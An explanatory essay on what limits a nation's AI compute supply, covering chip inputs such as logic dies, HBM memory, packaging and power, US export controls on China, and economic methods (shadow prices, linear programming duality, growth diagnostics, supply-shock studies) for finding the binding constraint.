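# What Limits a Nation's AI Compute Supply: Finding the Binding Constraint

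## What a nation's AI compute supply consists of

A country's AI compute supply is the computing power for artificial intelligence that it can add and run in a given period. Almost all of that power comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres to train AI models and serve their users. Making and running such a chip takes a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the calculations), fast memory, a packaging process that joins the two, skilled people, and electricity. Usually only one or two of these inputs limit output at any moment. Economists call such an input the binding constraint. Producers already use all of it they can get, and a little more would raise output, while the other inputs have slack.

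It matters which input is the binding constraint because governments act on inputs one at a time. The United States restricts what China can buy, and many countries subsidise chip factories at home. If packaging lines are running at full capacity while memory makers hold unsold stock, a subsidy for a new memory factory would add no AI chips that year, and an embargo on memory would have little effect on its target until the surplus ran out. The same subsidy or embargo aimed at packaging would change chip output much sooner.

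### What enters the count

The sum for one year is short:

net additions = chips made at home + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired

A chip counts toward a nation's AI compute supply only when it has power and is running, which excludes many chips that appear in sales figures.

The installed stock is the compute left in place from earlier years, and net additions are the flow. Unlike in most industries, the stock of AI compute does not dwarf the flow. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes many of the open estimates in this field, put the world's cumulative stock at the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip used as the common unit. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output for 2026 alone at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. The January stock needs over 10 gigawatts of electricity,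 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the newest year accounts for 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 percent, of everything sold so far, and the newest two years account for 84 percent. Because most chips are so new, retirements barely matter yet, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract them. At the same growth rate, a country that stopped adding chips would lose about 60 percent of its share of world compute within a year, even if it kept all its machines.

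Delays between the sale of chips and their use matter more when compute is growing quickly. Chip vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* allows for weeks or months more before the chips are working in a data centre. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, assume four months between sale and deployment. If compute sold grew 2.5-fold a year and every chip took four months to deploy, about a quarter of all compute ever sold would not yet be running. Chips can also stall for political reasons. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Even if they have been recorded as sold, those chips do not yet add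 to the compute available in mainland China.

Chips counted as domestic production can depend on foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the leading 2025 chip from the Chinese company Huawei, found logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The chip counts as Chinese production in the sum, although China could not have made it in that form without those parts.

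### Where a chip is, who owns it, who uses it

A chip can be located in one country, owned from a second and used from a third. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where companies are headquartered from where the work takes place across the supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland have links to nine positions in the chain, but only one of these involves work in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have a link to one position, but four have operations in Vietnam. According to the report, neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

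Compute can also be rented. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Chinese customers also rent compute in foreign data centres, which US rules generally permit, subject to restrictions on end use and a check against sanctions lists. The sum above counts a server in Malaysia as part of Malaysia's supply even if engineers in Shanghai rent it. A control on chip shipments can therefore shrink China's supply by more than it shrinks the compute that Chinese companies use.

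Few governments or companies publish where chips end up, so the figures by country are estimates. Epoch AI uses customs records, a method that relies on Taiwan packaging nearly all advanced AI chips. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

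Customs data are incomplete, however. American chip production and recorded chip imports together account for only about half of the chips used in the United States, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), probably because many chips enter the country inside finished goods. For China, the larger gap is smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. If the legal two thirds is held fixed, China's total ranges from about 1.6 million to about 2.9 million H100 equivalents. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

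### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips to sell. Google designs its own with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs its own through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. All four outsource the manufacturing, almost entirely to TSMC. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. It prints the circuits on 12-inch silicon wafers, and each wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses two dies side by side.

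The logic die cannot compute until data reaches it, and ordinary memory on a circuit board delivers data too slowly. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, a standard memory module has 64 data lanes, while one stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has 2,048 and moves 40 times as much data per second. A circuit board's wires are too wide and too far apart to carry that many lanes to a chip, so the stack has to go inside the chip's own package, less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor. Each stack has up to 16 memory dies, one on top of another. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM.

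Advanced packaging mounts the logic dies and HBM on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring connects them, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. A Blackwell package holds two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC also does this work for virtually all high-end AI chips, using a process called CoWoS. Packaging failures are expensive because one can ruin both good dies and good memory.

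Assemblers then combine the finished chips with ordinary processors, storage and networking to make servers, which go into a data centre that provides cooling and power. Epoch AI estimates that the parts and assembly of the chips cost Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon about $53 billion in 2025, excluding this surrounding equipment. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it.

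Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Cottier and Bye allow another four months between sale and deployment. On these assumptions, a chip starts running roughly half a year after its wafer is finished, so an interruption in wafer supply would take about that long to affect data centres.

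### H100-equivalents

The number of AI chips a country has is a misleading measure of its compute, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, 何 reports, partly because it relies on weaker chips. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). They take the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, divide it by the H100's figure, and multiply by the number of chips.

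For example, Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 of an H100. Those chips provide 105,000 × 0.76, or about 80,000 H100e, and some 8,000 older chips bring the total to 81,000. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because they could not count the chips. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from cooling equipment in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably fill them. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

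H100e is based on paper specifications and omits memory bandwidth, software and networking. Nvidia's H200 scores exactly 1 because it has the same logic die as the H100, but its larger, faster memory lets it produce up to 1.9 times as much output on a large language model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably fall further short of their paper performance. Huawei makes up for some of the weakness of each chip by linking 384 of them into one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. H100e can also understate growth: Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Small differences in H100e therefore mean little, but the gap between the United States and China, about seven to one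 since 2022, looks too large for any of these corrections to close.

### The US export controls of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, has restricted China's access to this supply chain in three main rounds.

- 7 October 2022: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips and for anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer. It did the same for chipmaking equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced logic (16 or 14 nm and below, with non-planar transistors), DRAM memory at 18 nm half-pitch or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Americans also needed a licence to support such factories.
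- 17 October 2023: the Bureau rewrote the chip thresholds around total processing performance and performance density. This caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the 2022 limits. The new rules also covered more chipmaking tools, including some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, and extended the licence requirement for chips to dozens of other countries through which China might obtain them.
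- 2 December 2024: the Bureau restricted sales of HBM itself for the first time. It also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and put 140 more entities, most of them Chinese, on its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

Washington has since changed the terms for individual chips several times.

### Two supply chains

In the US-led supply chain, American companies design the chips, Taiwan fabricates and packages most of them, and South Korea supplies most of the memory. The United States therefore gets nearly all its new compute from the import term in the sum above, even though American companies own most of the finished machines. It can buy at every stage of the chain, but it is limited by how fast each stage can expand.

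China cannot buy from abroad at some stages of the chip supply chain. Huawei is its leading chip designer, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. SMIC, its main foundry, makes logic dies, and CXMT makes memory. China's logic manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC's, and CXMT is three to four years behind the leading memory makers, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). Chinese factories cannot buy the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and have limited access to the better deep ultraviolet machines. China's legal imports have also been unreliable. When Washington tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of China's AI compute, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

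China is much closer to the United States in data centre capacity than in AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. That is a US lead of a little over two to one, compared with about seven to one in AI compute. The comparison is rough because the figures cover data centres in general, including many that could not house AI servers, but it suggests that China has a greater shortage of chips than of places to put them.

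## What it means for an input to be the binding constraint

Saying that China is shorter of chips than of data centres means that chips are the binding constraint. Slack is the amount of an input left over at the current level of output. The shadow price of an input is the extra output that producers would get from one more unit of it. An input binds when it has no slack and its shadow price is above zero. The second condition is needed because two inputs can run out at the same time, and then more of either one alone adds nothing.

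### An example with four inputs

AI chips have a fairly rigid recipe. A Blackwell package needs eight HBM stacks, and a ninth stack cannot make up for a missing logic die. Economists describe this kind of production with a fixed-proportions function, also called a Leontief function after the economist Wassily Leontief:

output = min(x1/a1, x2/a2, ..., xn/an)

Here x1 is the amount of input 1 that producers have, and a1 is the amount needed to make one unit of output. Each ratio is the output that would be possible if all the other inputs were unlimited. Actual output equals the smallest ratio.

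Suppose that in one quarter a country has enough logic dies for 500,000 chips, enough packaging capacity for 450,000 and enough power for 600,000. It also has 3.2 million HBM stacks, and each chip needs eight.

output = min(500,000, 3,200,000/8, 450,000, 600,000) = 400,000 chips

| Input | Chips it allows | Slack, in chips | Gain from a little more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 500,000 | 100,000 | none |
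| HBM | 400,000 | 0 | 1/8 of a chip per stack |
| Packaging | 450,000 | 50,000 | none |
| Power | 600,000 | 200,000 | none |

HBM is the binding constraint. Eight more stacks allow one more chip, so the shadow price of a stack is one eighth of a chip. If a fire destroyed 10 percent of packaging capacity, the remaining lines could still package 405,000 chips, so output would stay at 400,000. Losing 10 percent of the HBM would reduce output by 40,000 chips.

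The shadow price of one eighth holds only for the next 400,000 stacks. With those, the country could make 450,000 chips, which would fill its packaging lines. Packaging would then be the binding constraint, and more HBM would not raise output until packaging capacity grew too. Doubling the HBM supply would therefore raise output by only 12.5 percent.

### The linear programme and its dual

The same problem can take the form of a linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression within linear limits. Let Q be the number of chips:

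maximise Q
subject to:

- Q ≤ 500,000 (logic)
- 8Q ≤ 3,200,000 (HBM)
- Q ≤ 450,000 (packaging)
- Q ≤ 600,000 (power)
- Q ≥ 0

Every linear programme has a companion, its dual, with one price for each limit. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, interpret the dual as the problem of someone who wants to buy up all the inputs. The buyer tries to pay as little as possible in total, but has to offer at least as much for the inputs to a product as the product itself would bring in. With prices measured in chips, the example becomes:

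minimise 500,000 uL + 3,200,000 uH + 450,000 uP + 600,000 uE
subject to uL + 8uH + uP + uE ≥ 1, with no price below zero

The buyer has to value the inputs for one chip at one chip or more, and can divide that value among the four inputs in any way. If the buyer puts all of it on one input, the country's whole stock costs 600,000 chips for power, 500,000 for logic, 450,000 for packaging and 400,000 for HBM. HBM is the cheapest choice, so uH is 1/8 and the other three prices are zero. The total of 400,000 equals the output in the original problem, and the two are equal in every linear programme that has an optimal solution.

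A rule called complementary slackness connects the two problems. For each input, shadow price × slack = 0. An input with slack therefore has a shadow price of zero, since an extra unit would also go unused. McCarl and Spreen point out that an input with no slack can still have a shadow price of zero.

Shadow prices can also be measured in money. Suppose a finished chip sells for $24,000 more than the cost of all its parts except memory. One more stack is then worth $3,000, which is the most a producer should pay for it, according to Van Roy and Mason's *Duality*. If producers could buy unlimited stacks at $500, the shadow price could not stay above $500, because they would keep buying until it fell. A shadow price far above the market price therefore means that something other than price is keeping producers from buying more, such as an export ban or a sold-out supplier.

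### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and costly inputs

"Bottleneck", "chokepoint" and "binding constraint" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A bottleneck is the stage of production with the least capacity relative to demand. In the example, HBM manufacturing is the bottleneck and the HBM stack is the binding constraint. The distinction is useful when a stage has several inputs, because the remedy depends on which one is short. A packaging plant, for instance, may be the bottleneck because it lacks machines or because it lacks trained staff. A chokepoint is an input that a few suppliers control and could withhold, whether or not it currently binds.

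The most expensive input is also a poor guide to the binding constraint. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 52 percent of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on chip components in early 2024, and packaging for 19 percent. Yet packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory became the bottleneck later in 2025, and its share of spending reached 63 percent by the end of the year. Shortages raise prices, which can increase an input's share of spending, but memory's share also grew because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

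An input with few suppliers is a chokepoint, but it is not necessarily the binding constraint. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 and advanced packaging 8,100. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores only 4,174, yet it was the scarcest of the three in late 2025.

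A shadow price measures the effect of a small change in supply, so it can miss the danger of a chokepoint, which is a large loss of supply. In the example, packaging has a shadow price of zero, but a supplier that withheld half of it would cut output from 400,000 to 225,000 chips. Akimitsu similarly argues that a concentrated input is often such a small part of the final product's cost that a higher price hardly matters, and the threat is losing the input altogether. TSMC's packaging is a difficult case because in late 2024 it was both a chokepoint and a binding constraint. TSMC then expanded and the shortage eased, but its packaging is still a chokepoint.

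The input that is slowest to expand is not always the one that binds. A new advanced logic factory takes two to four years or more to build, 何 reports. Packaging grew much faster. Estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Packaging still bound first, because the four big American chip designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. They could get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but there was no comparable group of packaging customers to outbid. Slow expansion matters more once designers can no longer get more capacity this way, because the shortage then lasts for years. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips move to the 3 nm node.

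Public attention is an even less reliable guide to the binding constraint. Much of the debate about China's AI chips concerns whether SMIC can make advanced logic without the newest lithography machines. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected Huawei to be able to make millions of chips and then run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the following year. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million logic dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's account of the firm's research. At two dies per Ascend 910C, that is enough for about 1.45 million chips, or almost two years of production at the 805,000 units SemiAnalysis projected for 2025. Because the stockpile will run out, the debate about lithography may have been early rather than wrong.

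### When several inputs bind together

If packaging in the example, like HBM, were enough for exactly 400,000 chips, adding more of either one alone would not raise output, but losing some of either would reduce it at once. McCarl and Spreen give a small example of the same kind, in which raising a limit from 100 to 101 adds no profit and lowering it to 99 reduces profit by two units. They conclude that the shadow price in such cases depends on whether the limit is raised or lowered. A government subsidy for one of the tied inputs therefore fails unless the other grows as well, while an embargo on either one cuts output immediately.

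Near-ties between inputs are probably common, because companies match their orders. A chip designer that can get HBM for 400,000 chips has little reason to pay for 500,000 sets of logic dies. Epoch AI describes logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM as all having been in tight supply since 2023, but this does not mean that more of each one alone would have raised output.

Two inputs can also bind at once when a producer makes more than one product. Van Roy and Mason use the example of a carmaker with four kinds of capacity. Its profit is highest when it makes about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, which uses all of its metal stamping and engine assembly capacity but leaves slack in final assembly. Another 1 percent of stamping capacity would add $681,000 of profit, and another 1 percent of engine capacity would add $92,000, so both inputs bind but stamping limits profit more. A country that makes two designs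 of AI chip can be in the same position.

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applies this ranking to whole economies. It represents each distortion, such as a tax or a market failure, as a constraint with its own multiplier, which plays the role of a shadow price. Governments cannot fix everything at once, so it advises starting where the multiplier is largest rather than where the distortion is largest, since a very large distortion may have little effect on growth.

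### The time horizon

Within a quarter, producers are limited to existing capacity. Over two years they can add packaging and memory lines, but a logic factory begun today may not be ready. Suppose that in two years the country in the example doubles its HBM and packaging, increases power by half and increases logic by 30 percent. It would then have enough HBM for 800,000 chips, enough packaging and power for 900,000, and enough logic for only 650,000. Logic would be the binding constraint, although it had 100,000 chips' worth of slack at the start.

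Over a decade, producers can build new factories and power stations too. The limits are then the supply of chipmaking machines and skilled people, and how much investors will spend. Anyone who names a binding constraint therefore needs to say which period they mean.

Epoch AI's projections for Huawei show the binding constraint shifting within two years. The gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could produce with Chinese-made HBM alone is roughly the product of two ratios: how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and how much more compute it pairs with each gigabyte. The estimate is 73 × 2.7, or about 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. HBM supply explains most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 Huawei's weaker chips explain almost as much. Huawei cannot order more performance per chip, which depends on chip design, lithography and packaging. These therefore matter more to its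 output as its memory supply improves.

### What counts as output

Which input binds can depend on whether a government wants the most chips, as the example assumed, or the most computing power. An Nvidia H100 needs only five HBM stacks, compared with eight for a Blackwell (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). If the country made H100s, its 3.2 million stacks would be enough for 640,000 chips, but packaging would bind at 450,000, assuming each H100 took up as much packaging capacity as a Blackwell. The country would have more chips than if it made Blackwells, but less computing power, because a Blackwell does more than twice the work of an H100. A government that wanted the most computing power, measured in H100e, would therefore choose Blackwells, and HBM would bind.

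Huawei's position relative to Nvidia also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 give Huawei about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much compute in H100e. Half of those Huawei chips are the 950PR version of the Ascend 950, which uses a cheaper and slower memory than HBM. The 950DT has the same logic dies but uses HBM. Replacing a 950PR with a 950DT would raise memory bandwidth from 1.6 to 4 terabytes per second, but this gain would not show up in a count of chips or H100e.

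The right measure depends on what the chips are used for. Ma and Patterson of Google divide the work of answering a user into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel and is often limited by the speed of its arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and is limited by how fast data arrives from memory. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. If a country mostly serves chatbots and agents, memory will therefore tend to be the binding constraint in cases where a count in H100e would point to logic.

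### When demand or money runs out

Sometimes no physical input binds. If buyers in the example wanted only 350,000 chips, all four inputs would have slack and all four shadow prices would be zero. More HBM would not lead to more chips, and an embargo would have no effect unless it removed more than an eighth of the HBM supply. Hausmann and colleagues describe an equivalent case in a national economy, where heavy taxes on foreign borrowing may do little harm if the real problem is that few businesses want to invest.

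When money is the binding constraint, the most expensive input does matter most. Suppose each chip costs $30,000 to make and install and the country's companies can raise only $9 billion, enough for 300,000 chips. A 10 percent fall in the price of the most expensive input would free more money than a 10 percent fall in the price of any other.

Neither limit seems to apply to the US-led supply chain at present. Nvidia has indicated that worldwide production could fall about $100 billion short of its customers' needs next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines, which they would be unlikely to do if money were short. Demand is hard to know in advance, though. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) argues that announced demand is a poor guide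 to durable investment, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns that today's memory shortage could end in overcapacity.

Fear of weak demand can also cause a physical shortage later. 何 reports that memory makers cut investment in capacity in 2023 and 2024, and that TSMC and other leading manufacturers spent less on expansion in those years than in 2022. They had lost heavily in earlier gluts and doubted that the AI boom would last.

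## How economists find out which input binds

The four-input example gives every capacity and recipe, so its shadow prices are easy to calculate. Nobody has all of this information for a real country. Chip companies keep their yields, stocks and contract prices private, and no market quotes a shadow price. Development economists faced the same problem when trying to work out whether finance, roads or schooling was holding back a country's growth. Much of the method for finding a binding constraint comes from their work.

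### Growth diagnostics

Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, describes two older methods. Cross-country regressions estimate how much each policy adds to growth, assuming that a policy has the same effect everywhere and that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Benchmarking compares a country with its peers and flags the areas where it lags. Both work poorly for AI chips, which need inputs in fixed proportions. Spare logic dies cannot make up for missing HBM, and a country can be years behind in an input and still have more of it than it can use.

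Hausmann and colleagues advise starting with the constraint that has the largest multiplier because reforms can have side effects. Carrying out whichever reforms are politically possible may achieve nothing or even do harm. For instance, if a tariff protects a country's makers of finished goods, cutting the tariff on their parts draws more resources into an industry that is already too large. Such side effects are hard to predict, so the safest choice is the reform with the largest direct effect, which side effects are least likely to cancel.

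To find that reform, they use a decision tree based on a simple model of growth:

growth = k × [r(1 − t) − c]

Here r is the return on investment, t is the share of it that investors lose to taxes or expropriation, c is the cost of finance, and k measures how readily people put off spending. Growth can be slow because r is low, t is high or c is high. These are the first three branches of the tree, and each one divides again. A low r, for example, may come from bad infrastructure, a lack of skilled people or outdated technology. The analyst follows the branch that the evidence supports and drops the others.

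A similar tree for AI compute would start with whether buyers want more chips than they can get, then whether they could pay for them, and only then turn to missing physical inputs. Finished chips waiting in warehouses for a grid connection would suggest that electricity is the constraint, while empty halls with power would suggest that chips are. Within chip production, parts pile up in front of the stage that lacks something. Unpackaged logic dies and idle packaging lines suggest a shortage of HBM, while unsold HBM and packaging lines running at full capacity suggest a shortage of packaging capacity.

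Hausmann and colleagues' comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows why the quantity of an input is a poor guide to whether it binds. Around 2000 both countries saved little, had poorly educated workforces by Latin American standards and grew slowly. In Brazil, savings were clearly scarce. The overnight interest rate in 1998 was more than 30 percent after inflation, foreign lenders charged a premium of about 12 percentage points, and foreign debt had reached 4.6 times annual exports. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in the region, and its banks had so much spare money that they lent to companies in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, investment did not rise. Brazil's wage premium for schooling was also close to the highest in Latin America, while El Salvador's was below average. More savings would have helped Brazil, but El Salvador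 lacked profitable new things to invest in.

### The four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is a general guide to looking for such symptoms. In Lippolis's summary, a constraint probably binds if its shadow price is high, if output changes when it loosens or tightens, if producers try to get round it, and if producers who need little of the constrained input do relatively well.

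A high shadow price for an AI chip input would show up as a market price far above the cost of production, a premium for immediate delivery, or buyers paying years in advance. Customers' reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines are one such sign. A high price alone is weaker evidence, because some inputs are expensive to make. Electricity, for example, can be expensive in a country that has plenty of it if the power stations burn expensive fuel. The test is whether the gap between what buyers would pay for an input and what it costs to supply is wider than for the other inputs.

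The most direct test is whether output rises when the supply of an input rises. If HBM binds, an extra delivery of stacks should lead to more finished chips about two months later, while an extra delivery of logic wafers should only add to the stock of dies. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani) gives an example from education. By 2005 average schooling in Ghana was not far behind Mexico's, but income per person had stagnated. Thailand had added less schooling and become much richer. The test is harder to apply in a boom, because chip designers order more of everything at once. The supply of every input then rises along with output, so every input seems to bind.

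A workaround helps identify the binding input when it requires a real sacrifice and is aimed at one input. Smuggling and renting foreign servers show that AI chips are scarce in China, but not which input Chinese factories lack. Huawei's decision to sell a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory instead of HBM points to memory as the constraint. A company short of power might buy its own generators instead of waiting for the grid, and one short of packaging might design a chip that needs no interposer. Stockpiles are ambiguous evidence. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies shows that it feared losing its supplier, but while the stockpile lasts, logic is less likely to limit its output.

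Hausmann illustrated the fourth test with the Sahara, in an essay quoted in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Few animals thrive there, and a large share of those that do are camels, which need little water. Hippopotamuses, which need a lot, are very rare. An observer could infer that water is the constraint without measuring rainfall. Similarly, a shortage of HBM should help AI chip designs that use little of it, and a shortage of power should help operators with efficient chips or spare grid connections. But a design may sell well for an unrelated reason, such as better software, so the comparison should also cover the period before the shortage.

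### Evidence from sudden shocks

A fire, an earthquake or an export ban changes the supply of one input for reasons unrelated to demand, which solves the main problem with testing whether output moves when that supply changes.

The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 cut Japanese manufacturing production by about 15 percentage points within a month, and production did not return to trend until July. US imports from Japan dropped by about 20 points in April, once the ships already at sea had arrived. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used the disruption to measure how easily American factories could replace Japanese parts. They linked confidential US Census records to company ownership data to identify the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which bought about 22 percent of their inputs from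 Japan, compared with 1 percent for other firms. They compared these subsidiaries with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry. Monthly output figures did not exist, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy for output.

Output fell by almost the same percentage as imports of parts, and at the same time, as expected if production uses inputs in fixed proportions. The economists also estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another and is zero when they cannot substitute at all. For the Japanese subsidiaries, it was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's capital and labour. For other firms that bought from Japan, the elasticity between materials was somewhat higher, at 0.42 to 0.62.

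Even a company with a flexible recipe would cut output in step with its imports if it could shrink all its other inputs at the same time. The subsidiaries, however, kept most of their workers. They had people and machines available that could not make up for the missing parts, so the equal falls in imports and output are evidence of a rigid recipe. The estimates describe a disruption of a few months. With years to adjust, the same firms could have found other suppliers or redesigned their products.

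*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) covers many more events. It uses 41 US natural disasters between 1978 and 2013, each of which lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. Listed US companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, so the economists could identify the major customers of companies in disaster areas. They left out customers within 300 miles of the supplier because the disaster might have hit those customers directly.

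When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points and their shares lost about 1 percent of their value. For each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The customers did not make up these sales later. There was no effect in years when a supplier and customer were not doing business with each other, so a general fall in demand is an unlikely explanation.

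The damage spread only when the supplier made something specific. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specificity by whether the supplier's industry sells differentiated goods, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it holds. HBM and advanced packaging would probably count as specific on all three measures. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, even though the disaster had not touched them. A shortage of HBM should likewise leave makers of packaging substrates with unsold stock, which is another symptom to look for.

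Both studies measure losses, and a large loss is weak evidence of whether an input was binding beforehand. In the four-input example, losing half the packaging capacity cuts output even though packaging had slack. Small losses are better evidence, because if losing 5 percent of an input reduces output immediately, its slack and stocks must have been less than 5 percent.

### Hulten's theorem and where it fails

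Economists also have a shortcut that needs no earthquake. The American economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that in an efficient economy a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's size:

percentage change in output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

The same logic applies to the inputs of a single producer. A company that minimises its costs buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much output as the last dollar spent on any other. If an input accounts for 5 percent of the company's costs, 1 percent more of it therefore adds about 0.05 percent to output. On this view, economists could rank the inputs to an AI chip by their cost shares alone.

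David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that the rule can fail badly when the change is large, because an input's share of spending changes as the input becomes scarce. If buyers can easily switch to something else, the share falls and each further loss does less damage. If they cannot, the price rises faster than the quantity falls, so the share grows and each further loss does more damage.

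A standard production function shows the size of the difference. Let x be the fraction of the input that remains, s its initial share of costs and σ the elasticity of substitution, and hold all other inputs fixed:

output = [s·x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes x^s, and the input's share of costs never changes. The table uses a share of 5 percent and the two elasticities that Boehm and colleagues found for the Japanese subsidiaries.

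| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 1% of the input disappears | Output lost if 50% disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 13% |
| 0.03 | 0.06% | 45% |

Hulten's rule works in every row for a 1 percent loss, but losing half of an input that makes up 5 percent of spending can reduce output by almost half. At an elasticity of 0.2, the input's share of spending would rise from 5 percent to about 46 percent as the loss grew to 50 percent. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for this effect more than doubled the estimated cost of the 1970s oil shocks to the world economy. In 2022, economists used the same mathematics to estimate what losing Russian gas would cost Germany.

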